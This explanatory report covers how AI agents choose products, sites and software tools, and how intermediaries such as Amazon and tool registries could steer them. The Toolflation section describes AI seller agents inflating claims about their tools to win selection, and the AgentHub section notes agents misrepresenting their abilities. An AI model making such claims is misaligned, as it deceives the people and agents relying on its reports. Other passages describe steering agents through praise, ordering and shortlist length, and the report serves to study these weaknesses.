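A preference for certain sources can also be reasonable. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with equivalent content and different source names. Models chose the medical journal NEJM 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. When an agent can't inspect a product, a shop's reputation is useful evidence. Preferring a source becomes a problem when the agent relies on the name despite having better information.

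Deliberately misleading web pages are another risk. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted false recommendations in search results. Agents endorsed them in 0% to 31.4% of cases, depending on the model.

### Remedies for source preferences

Khan and colleagues had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet barely reduced the bias, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist sources.

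Hiding the source works better. In Song and colleagues' tests, it narrowed the gap between preferred and avoided sites by almost 12 percentage points on average, though some preference remained. Most of the effect came from the web address alone. But hiding the source removes useful information, such as whether a shop is trustworthy, and an agent eventually needs the address to place an order.

Another approach is to fill in missing details. If a listing has no price, an agent may assume that a familiar retailer is cheap. Song and colleagues tested five models on pairs of equally suitable products, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. The models chose the preferred shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same suitable price to both listings cut that rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. An intermediary could do the opposite and leave out details that would help less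 familiar sellers.

Song and colleagues also tried to correct the assumption with instructions. Telling the models that a site's address had no bearing on price changed almost nothing, but telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. The second instruction replaces one unsupported belief with another, and whoever writes the agent's instructions could use the same method to steer it.

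Training can address the cause more directly. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the one that better met the request. In tests with equally suitable products, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time before training. This fell to 50% to 52% after training on data in which Amazon had the better product in half the pairs, but rose to about 80% when Amazon had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. A developer could therefore accidentally create a source preference by training on data in which one shop usually had the better product.

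Agents can also resist an intermediary's favouritism if they see enough of the market. Khan and colleagues gave models lists of Amazon sellers offering the same product, and compared their choices with Amazon's BuyBox algorithm, which picks the default seller. BuyBox heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped, while the models gave more weight to price and ratings. The models also responded to the user's priorities. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. This protection depends on the agent receiving the full list of sellers, because it would have nothing to compare if Amazon showed it only the default offer.

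### How far the results apply to newer models

A test of one model can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the released version, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. Some products lost around a quarter of all purchases in their category, although nothing in the shop had changed. Between August and September 2025, the top row's implied share for Gemini 2.5 Flash also rose from 59% to 66%, with the same model name and instructions. Results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed about the same.

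Newer models have improved most at spotting a clear best option. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1% discount on one of eight identical products 64% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 0.5% of the time. But in a poster on ACES, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that the next generation (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview) still shows the same general pattern. Position effects vary by model, sponsored tags make a product less likely to be chosen, and endorsements make it much more likely to be chosen. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), which measures how much extra a seller could charge because of a marketing cue, still found a strong bias towards options that come first.

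How much a model reasons before it answers may matter more than its age. The original ACES experiments left out reasoning models and turned reasoning off where possible. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, varied the amount of reasoning across 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the agents with data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low rank made them less likely to look at a product, but by a smaller margin than for people. They were least likely to look at products in the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning. The ACES figures may therefore overstate the position effect for agents that reason at length, but may still be a fair guide to the fast, cheap agents a company might use for routine purchases.

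Source preferences may not fade in the same way. Khan and colleagues found them stronger in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them stronger in newer models within the Qwen and Llama families. This may be because more capable models have learned more about which names people trust.

An intermediary can use order to steer agents, but not reliably, because the best position differs between models and can change with an update. Endorsements are more dependable. In ACES, they made every model more likely to choose the endorsed option, both on pages and in text lists, and lost most of their effect only when the instructions made price the priority. Advertising labels tend to make agents less likely to choose an option, which gives the intermediary a reason to hide them. Among the remedies tested, the best protection for users is to state clearly what matters to them and use an agent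 that gets complete information on each option, but neither helps with options that the discovery layer never returns.

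## How do AI agents come to use one tool or service rather than another?

A shopping agent can usually compare prices and ratings. An agent that needs a software tool, such as a weather service or a translator, often has little to go on except a short text by the tool's publisher. Between that text and the agent's decision there are five steps:

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
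| Registration | A publisher submits the tool to a registry | The publisher and the registry's admission rules |
| Description | The entry gets a name, a description and an input format | Usually the publisher |
| Retrieval | A search program scores entries against the request | Whoever runs the search |
| Shortlist | The top few entries go to the model | Whoever runs the search, or the agent's developer |
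| Choice | The model reads the shortlist and calls one tool | The model, as its developer trained and instructed it |

Small setups skip the middle of this process. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a person browses a marketplace such as Glama and connects the agent to a few servers, each of which offers one or more tools. The application then passes every tool's details to the model. A marketplace could therefore steer this agent only by influencing the person who set it up.

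With thousands of tools, the details no longer fit. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, put a description at roughly 200 tokens, so 100 tools take up 20,000 tokens before the model reads the request. A search program therefore picks a few, usually by how similar each description is to the request. It can count shared words, or it can use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of a request $q$ and a description $d$ is then commonly

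$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

The ranking method makes a large difference. In one of Repantis and colleagues' tests, with 100 candidate tools per request, word matching ranked the right tool first 33% of the time, while a vector method did so 60% of the time. Word matching did badly partly because some tools had unhelpful names, such as "reflect_notes" for questions about time dilation. An intermediary could choose whichever method favoured its own tools, much as Apollo used ranking criteria that suited its owners.

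### Choosing between equivalent services

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the last step on its own. They grouped services from the RapidAPI marketplace into ten clusters of five that do the same job, such as weather forecasting. For each cluster, they generated 100 requests that all five services could handle. They gave every request to each of seven models five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

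A model with no preference would choose each service 20% of the time. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the departure from this as

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to service $i$. This is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal. They calculated it for services and again for positions in the list, then averaged the two:

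| Model | Service bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

For comparison, a model that always chose the first service in the list would average 0.4, as would one that always chose the same provider. A model would have the same position bias as DeepSeek, 0.50, if it chose the first service 70% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time.

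A service's position usually decided the choice when a model had no favourite in the cluster, but tended to matter little when the model strongly preferred one service. Most of the models also favoured the same services, much as the models in Song and colleagues' tests favoured the same sites.

The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the request. A good match therefore helps a tool both get onto the shortlist and get picked from it. When Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each cluster, about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted. Changing only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. Together, however, all the features they measured, including length and readability, explained less than 40% of the variation between services.

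Some of the rest may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens full of one service's details, and that service's share of choices in its cluster rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider whose documentation is all over the web could have a similar advantage that doesn't come from any registry.

In one proposed remedy, a second model removes the services that can't do the job, and a program picks one of the rest at random. The filter almost never let through an unsuitable service, but it wrongly removed 11% of the suitable ones. The final choices were spread much more evenly across services.

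Random choice works well only if the services are equivalent. The baker's four shortlisted suppliers all sell suitable boxes, but picking among them at random would cost $75 more on average than buying from Supplier 1. Random choice also rewards companies for listing duplicates, since a company that owned three of five equivalent listings would get 60% of the calls.

### Praise and inflated claims

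Praise that an agent cannot check can make it more likely to choose a tool. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), an updated version of *Agent-Facing Information Design in LLM Tool Registries*, added such praise, for example "a world-class weather forecast tool", to one of two otherwise equivalent descriptions. Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% with GPT-5.4-mini. A verifiable detail, such as the forecast's resolution, did no better than a single superlative. Promotional wording had little consistent effect in *BiasBusters*, but that result came from comparing descriptions as providers had written them.

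Praise sometimes led agents to choose tools that couldn't do the job. One request involved a 300 MB file, and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time when that tool was praised. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the region or language it needed, so the problem was probably comparing numbers.

Changing the format helped more than warning the agent. When Wang put the limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices in such cases rose from 49% to 88%. In an earlier exploratory experiment, a warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of five models. Wang's main results cover two small models choosing between two tools, and are provisional until independent raters check the phrases. The effect of combined praise also appeared, at 35 and 31 percentage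 points, in task areas that Wang had set aside until the analysis was finalized.

If every provider adds praise, none gains an advantage, but any provider that stops will lose business. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when providers hand this competition to AI agents. They took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from the Apify store, and ran each on 30 products or accounts to record which of 12 facts it returned. This gave them 360 questions per platform with known results for every tool.

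Buyer agents, running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, chose a tool for each question from descriptions of up to 300 characters. Each tool had a seller agent whose only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. The seller could see a real sample of the tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and it could rewrite its description before each of 19 further rounds.

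Sellers running on all five models tested came to claim more than their tools delivered. On Amazon, the original descriptions each named an average of 0.4 facts that the tool failed to return for most products. This rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tool that could answer the most questions usually lost business:

| Sellers' model | Best tool's share, Amazon (about 63% at the start) | Best tool's share, Instagram (about 80% at the start) |
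|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

Buyers were mostly unharmed under the first four models, because the business went to other tools that worked. Buyers succeeded more often in 11 of those 16 markets, because the new descriptions listed more of what each tool could do. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another until the descriptions looked alike. Buyers' success rate then fell from 77% to 40% on Instagram and from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%.

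When these buyers had no other basis for choosing, they picked the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time. Tang and colleagues shuffled the list for every question, so no particular tool benefited from its position. A registry with a fixed order could have sent most of those calls to a tool of its choice by listing it first. An intermediary that tolerates inflated descriptions therefore makes its control of the order more influential, because agents have less useful information to choose by.

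A real market might not deteriorate as far as those in the experiment, where buyers saw no vendor names, prices or usage figures, and all ten sellers in each market ran on the same model. In a shorter rerun with Gemini 3.8 Flash, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return kept the inflation mild. But vendors write their sellers' instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out.

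A platform that runs the tools could publish what each one returned, as Tang and colleagues suggest. Another approach is to stop publishers from controlling how their tools are described. *Cartograph* (2026), a proposed system for finding tools across several registries, lets its operator vouch for the text that the search program ranks, whatever the publisher wrote. This would limit inflated claims, but an operator with its own tools could describe them more generously than rival tools.

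### Shortlist length as a lever

Repantis and colleagues tested whether the number of tools on the shortlist should depend on the request. Their program goes down the ranked list one tool at a time and decides whether to stop. In training, it earned nothing if the right tool was missing from its list. If the right tool was there, the reward was

$$\log_2\frac{N}{K},$$

where $N$ is the number of tools in the registry and $K$ the number on the list. With 370 tools, a correct list of one earns 8.5 and a correct list of five earns 6.2. The program therefore learned to stop early when one tool clearly matched the request and to continue when none did.

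They then gave the lists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 120 requests and a registry of 370 tools:

| Shortlist | Right tool on the list | Model chose it when listed | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The model chose more accurately from the adaptive lists (93.1% against 87.1%), but those lists left out the right tool more often, so lists of five tools did slightly better overall. The same happened on requests of medium difficulty, where the right tool ranked second to fifth. Lists of five always included that tool, and the model chose it 60.9% of the time. Adaptive lists included it for only 62.3% of these requests. When they did, the model chose it 76.8% of the time, so it made the right choice in about 48% of cases overall. These figures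 are rough because there were only 23 such requests.

If an agent receives a list with only one option, the ranking has already determined the choice. A longer list leaves more of the choice to the model, so the model's mistakes and its preference for certain positions have more effect on the result. With a short list, a small ranking error can also exclude an option entirely. If an out-of-date price puts Supplier 1 third, an agent can still find it in a list of four suppliers but not in a list of two.

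An intermediary could steer agents by varying how many tools it shows, while still ranking them correctly and leaving their descriptions unchanged. Suppose it shows one tool whenever its own ranks first, and five whenever a rival's does. In Repantis and colleagues' test, when the right tool ranked first, the model chose it every time from a list of one and 95% of the time from a list of five. At those rates, the intermediary would keep all the requests its own tool was best for, while rivals would lose about one in twenty of theirs. The intermediary could defend the varying length as a way to improve accuracy, so an auditor would have to compare list lengths when different owners' tools came first.

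### Who can demote or remove a tool

An intermediary can also demote a tool or remove it from the registry altogether. Registry designs differ in who has this power and what evidence remains afterwards:

| Design | Example | Who can demote or remove an entry | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | MCP Registry | Its maintainers can remove entries but do not rank them | Usually the whole entry, marked "deleted" |
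| Company-run | A registry on Amazon's AgentCore platform | The company, sometimes automatically | Test results and a log that the company keeps |
| Federated | AGNTCY Agent Directory | Each operator, for its own copy | Copies held by other operators |

The official MCP Registry has little power over what agents choose. Model Context Protocol's charter for the group that runs it excludes ranking servers on behalf of users from the group's work. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, a removed server's details normally stay available, but the maintainers can erase them in extreme cases, such as when the details themselves are unlawful. Publishers can appeal a removal publicly on GitHub. They cannot currently delete a server or change the details of a published version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

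This restraint leaves ranking to other registries and marketplaces, which copy the official entries and decide how to present them. In its launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025) expected them to serve their users "in opinionated ways". They can also be much larger than the official registry, which had about a tenth as many servers as the marketplace Smithery in February 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026). The marketplaces that agents use can therefore leave out a server that remains in good standing in the official registry. Some marketplaces also moderate more actively than the official registry. ClawHub, a registry for the AI agent OpenClaw, can hide listings that appear unsafe or misleading, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

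Company-run registries can tie visibility to test results. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built such a registry on AgentCore for six agents that handle personnel questions. Only agents with "published" status appear in search results, and a fall in an agent's test scores can trigger automatic demotion. The choice of test can therefore decide whether an agent appears. Agents that used Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, above the pass mark of 0.70, but 0.22 in longer conversations. Kang and Wang counted the longer conversations and kept those agents out of the search results. That was probably right for users, but a company could instead pick the test its own agents pass.

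Federated designs make it harder to remove an entry everywhere. In the AGNTCY directory, which Singh and colleagues compare with other designs, a record's identifier is calculated from its contents. Any operator can host an identical copy, and an altered record gets a different identifier, so nobody can quietly change what a publisher wrote. But the software that searches the directory still has to filter and rank the results, so whoever supplies it can steer agents through those choices.

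The experiments show that steering would work, but none of these studies or policies documents a registry deliberately steering agents. Wang also knew of no tool registry that auctions its top positions, as search engines do.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry that would make such steering easier to question. It would return each candidate with the reasons for including it, such as how well it fits the request, how recent the evidence for its abilities is and whether it is still supported. To prevent unexplained removals, the registry would also record every change of status, with a date and a reason, in a log that allows additions but no edits.

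The reasons would be only as good as the evidence behind them. Pautsch and colleagues tried to gather such evidence by interviewing candidate agents, in a test with eight agents and 24 requests. Text search alone put the right agent first 83% of the time and took about half a second. Adding the interviews lowered the accuracy to 74% and took 101 seconds, and some agents misrepresented what they could do. The intermediary would also write the reasons itself, and only for the candidates it returned. If it left out Supplier 1, the cheapest, the baker's agent would get four explanations that didn't mention that supplier.

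## Who decides which sellers and sites an AI agent can reach?

An agent cannot choose an option that never becomes eligible. Suppose Supplier 1 has the best price and an agent picks it 95% of the time when it is listed, but only 60% of the places the agent searches list it. The baker then gets the best price 57% of the time (0.60 × 0.95). A perfect agent would raise that only to 60%, while listing Supplier 1 everywhere would raise it to 95%.

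An intermediary steers by omission when it keeps an option out of the candidate set to serve its own interests. The agent can't detect this, because it would get the same list if the missing supplier had gone out of business. The user sees even less than the agent. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) point out in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that a person searching Amazon can scroll past the sponsored listings, while a person who sends an agent gets a short list and never sees the products the agent dropped.

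Sites can also refuse agents access. The largest disputes over this in 2026 involved Amazon, which runs a store, a discovery layer and a shopping assistant.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon began with robots.txt, a file in which a website states which pages bots may fetch. In 2025, it added rules against bots from Anthropic, Perplexity, Google, Meta and others, according to Digiday. That November, it extended the rules to the bot that fetches live pages for ChatGPT users and the one that supplies ChatGPT's search engine. These bots help to answer around 50 million shopping queries a day, according to an OpenAI working paper cited in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). But the rules are not legally binding and a bot can ignore them, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes.

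The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that the company's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025. Its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, alleges that Comet's agent posed as a human customer by presenting itself as Google Chrome.

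The main legal question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Perplexity's assistant shops there. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2016 that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026, a district court used similar reasoning to bar Perplexity's assistant from the store because Amazon had not authorised it, regardless of what its users had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

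The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. It reasoned that the assistant acts only when its user tells it to, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, and the underlying case continues.

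In ruling on a preliminary ban, the court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal act and a similar California law. It did not require Amazon to let in any agent. Amazon can still try to block agents by technical means, as it did later that month.

### The ban on Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, opens a browser there and asks the user before it spends money. Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon then blocked the agent, Bishop (2026) reported on 20 September in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. When Muse tries to shop at Amazon, a pop-up now appears with a notice that the agent is not authorised.

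It is unclear whether the Perplexity ruling would protect Muse. Muse also acts on its user's behalf, but it can do tasks on its own in Meta's cloud, so a court might be less willing to treat it as the user's tool.

Amazon said it applies the same policy to every outside agent. Some users reported similar trouble with OpenAI's Dots and another agent, Instinct, according to IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on 17 November that Amazon had never ruled out admitting such agents and was talking to each of the companies, but he wanted a good customer experience and a fair exchange of value first.

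### Amazon's reasons

Amazon argues that Muse is a security risk because it captures customers' login details and shops without disclosing that it is an agent or who runs it. According to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (Maruccia, 2026), Meta had said that Muse keeps login details in secure storage and that the AI never sees them. That answers only part of the complaint, because Amazon would still not know whether a person or an agent had placed an order. This also matters for liability, because if an agent orders the wrong washing machine, the user, the agent's developer and the store could all blame each other.

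Requiring agents to identify themselves would address much of this without shutting them out. Home Depot says it is willing to accept agents that do so before they shop. But Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse to identify its assistant to Amazon, which had already said it would not allow the assistant. An identification rule would work better if sites also promised not to reject agents merely because they belong to a competitor.

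Jassy also argued that shopping through outside agents was "still not great" and no more convenient than going directly to a retailer (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta’s Muse ‘not great’*). This is a weaker reason for a ban, because people who dislike an agent can stop using it, and a blocked agent can't improve at shopping on Amazon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse and more than a quarter of its users shopped with it.

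Amazon also has a financial motive. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product bypasses most of its ads. If a tenth of shopping moved to such agents and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose $6.8 billion a year. This has not happened yet. Advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, and Jassy said outside agents were not why it fell short of forecasts.

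Amazon keeps control of what shoppers see by running its own assistant. Alexa for Shopping began answering queries in Amazon's search bar by default in May, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon CEO Andy Jassy expects it to be the main agent people use to shop at Amazon, according to The Next Web's *Amazon wants Alexa for Shopping, not Muse, to be how people shop* (2026). He said the assistant's US users spend 50% more per order than other customers. The assistant may not have caused this, because people already planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help.

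Amazon is more open to outside AI that helps its sellers. In September, it released a test version of a plugin that brings sellers' Amazon data into Anthropic's Claude, according to *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026). So Amazon admits outside assistants on its own terms, at least where they don't come between it and a shopper.

### The argument from user choice

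Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose the software that shops for them, and accuses Amazon of caring more about showing them ads. The digital rights group EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and others supported Perplexity's appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The trade group News/Media Alliance (2026) sided with Amazon.

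The argument is strongest when the user has already chosen a product. If someone wants the deodorant they always buy, ordering it through an outside agent changes little except that they see fewer advertisements. The argument is weaker when the agent chooses the product, because Perplexity or Meta then decides what the user sees and could steer them just as Amazon could. Letting outside agents in gives users more discovery layers to choose from, but does not prevent any of those layers from steering them.

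### Shopify's default and other retailers' terms

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, took the opposite approach. It made its merchants' products available to Muse by default through its central catalogue, according to *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* (Purva, 2026). Merchants can withdraw from the catalogue, and can choose whether customers pay within Meta's service or on the merchant's own site. In March, Shopify had given ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft Copilot the same default access to products from all 4.8 million of its merchants, according to the newsletter *Your products just went live on ChatGPT*.

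This default determines whether a merchant who does nothing is eligible. A box supplier on Shopify is listed even if its owner has never heard of Muse. ChatGPT, by contrast, takes product feeds only from approved partners, so if Supplier 1 runs its own website and has never applied, ChatGPT can find it only by searching the web. An agent that searched only Shopify's catalogue wouldn't find it. Shopify's catalogue is open to many assistants, but it is still a discovery layer, and Shopify could steer agents by how it filters or ranks products.

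Other retailers fall between Amazon and Shopify. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) gives several examples:

- The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases.
- Tapestry, which owns fashion brands, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.
- Walmart sells through Google's Gemini assistant, but its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket once a shopper picks a Walmart product.

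Under Walmart's arrangement, the user's assistant chooses the first product, but Walmart can influence what else goes into the basket. A retailer could also admit only assistants that agree to such a handover. The European Commission objected to a similar condition when Google required rivals to become its business partners to gain equal prominence.

### Payment and advertising in AI assistants

Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, has argued that AI agents will show people products based on their preferences rather than paid placement, according to TechCrunch's *Shopify is preparing for AI shopping agents to change everything, exec says*. But that depends on the companies that run the agents, and those companies could sell placement.

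When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said that product results were unsponsored and unaffected by the fee merchants paid on each sale. This is consistent with its rule that using Instant Checkout can count in a merchant's favour, because that rule affects only which merchant gets the sale, not which products appear. A merchant could therefore lose sales by staying out of the programme, even if no rival had paid for its position.

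OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, for users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It labeled the ads, placed them below the answer, and said they did not affect the answer's content. Google also labels the ads it shows with its AI answers, and has long said that nobody can pay for a higher place in its ordinary results.

The evidence that advertising does not affect answers is mainly the companies' own assurances. A label shows which part of the page an advertiser paid for, but not whether the advertiser also influenced the rest. Agents also often receive advertisements without labels. An auditor could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements. If advertisers' products appeared more often in the answers on accounts with advertisements, that would be evidence that advertising affects answers. Finding no difference would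 be less informative, because a company could favour its advertisers in everyone's answers.

### What the user can see

A site can be missing from an agent's answer because the site refused the agent, because the assistant left it out, or because one company controls both the site and an assistant. These look different to the user:

| Who causes the omission | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
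| The site, by blocking the agent when it visits | Amazon and Muse | A notice that the agent is not authorised |
| The site, through its rules for bots | Amazon and ChatGPT | An answer that may lack the site's pages, often with no reason given |
| The assistant | What Amazon asked Meta to do | An answer without the site, and no error |
| A company on both sides | Amazon blocks other agents and offers Alexa for Shopping | An assistant that works well in the store, while others fail there |

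Users can see that Amazon blocks Muse, so they can go to Amazon and compare prices themselves. A private agreement between a store and an assistant's developer would be much harder to notice. If Meta had agreed to leave Amazon out of Muse, users would not have seen a pop-up explaining why.

A user who suspects an omission can ask the agent to open a specific product's page. An error message from the site suggests that it is blocking the agent. If the page opens normally, the assistant or its search service probably left the product out or ranked it too low for the agent to consider. This test works only for products the user already knows about, so the baker, who has never heard of Supplier 1, can't use it to find that supplier. Estimating how many such suppliers are missing requires comparing several sources.

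When a company runs both a shopping assistant and a store, shoppers can't tell from the assistant's answers which outside options are missing. Amazon sends its agent into other shops through Buy for Me but keeps other companies' agents out of its own store. A shopper can ask Alexa for Shopping to compare Amazon's price with an outside merchant's, but Amazon decides which outside products are eligible. An independent agent could check that comparison against the rest of the web, but not against Amazon's store. That is a large gap, because PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of US consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website.

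## How can favouritism be told apart from quality in a ranking?

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and other companies' products, and ranks them alongside offers from the sellers it hosts. When one of Amazon's offers ranks first, Amazon may have favoured it, or it may be the best one. Researchers use two tests to separate these explanations. A conditioning test checks whether a platform's own offers rank higher than rivals' offers with the same observed qualities. An outcome test checks whether its own offers perform worse than rivals' offers given equal prominence. The tests can give conflicting results, and neither shows directly whether shoppers were worse off.

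### The competition cases against Amazon

In 2021, Italy's competition authority fined Amazon for reserving the Prime label and other visibility benefits for sellers that used Amazon's warehousing and delivery. An EU case concerned the featured offer, or Buy Box, which determines a product's default seller. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) cites industry estimates that the default seller gets 80% to almost 90% of the product's sales. Amazon settled the case in 2022 by committing to treat all sellers equally when it picks the featured offer, and to show a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price or delivery. *Playing Favourites?* (Copenhagen Economics, 2026) cites these commitments and the Google fines as signs of regulators' growing interest in self-preferencing.

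The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, and the court set the trial for February 2027. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Amazon ranks its own products in search results above others it knows to be better. This allegation is about quality as well as position, so proving it requires evidence about quality, which the European Commission did not need for its 2026 decision against Google.

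### Comparing offers with the same observed qualities

A conditioning test is usually a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an offer's position. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, write the rank of product $j$ as

$$r_j = \lambda X_j + \alpha p_j + \psi A_j + \nu_j,$$

where $X_j$ stands for observed qualities such as rating and delivery speed, $p_j$ is the price, $A_j$ is 1 if the intermediary owns the product and 0 if it doesn't, and $\nu_j$ covers everything else. Rank 1 is the top of the list. If $\psi$ is −4, the intermediary's products appear four places higher than rivals' products with the same price and observed qualities.

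*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) applied this test to 3,019 Amazon searches, which a browser extension recorded from 184 people in the United States in 2022. Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search, but they also tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. After the researchers accounted for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the title matched the search, the gap fell to 3.8 places. Sponsored products ranked 6.6 places higher after the same adjustments, so the advantage of being an Amazon brand was more than half that of a paid listing. Other well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, had no detectable advantage.

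Those 3.8 places could still reflect quality that the researchers couldn't see. Amazon knows how often people click on and buy each product, but Farronato and colleagues point out that they didn't have this data.

The baker's case shows how an auditor can mistake a fair ranking for a biased one when data on quality is missing. Suppose the company that runs the discovery layer owns Supplier 4, and 1% of Supplier 4's boxes arrive crushed, compared with 6% of a rival's. Both charge $1,150 and have the same rating. A fair ranking that accounts for damage puts Supplier 4 first. An auditor who sees only prices and ratings can't tell the two offers apart, and wrongly reports favouritism because the owner's is ranked higher. If the rival had the sturdier boxes, the same missing data could hide real favouritism.

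Past sales partly reflect quality, since buyers who receive crushed boxes stop ordering, but they also depend on where a product ranked before. Suppose Supplier 4 and an equally good rival would each get 500 orders a year in equal positions. The intermediary puts Supplier 4 first for a year, and it gets 900 orders while the rival gets 300. If the intermediary then switches to ranking by past sales, an auditor who controls for past sales will find Supplier 4 exactly where its sales predict and will see no favouritism, even though favouritism produced its lead in sales. Review counts have the same flaw, because products that sell more collect more reviews.

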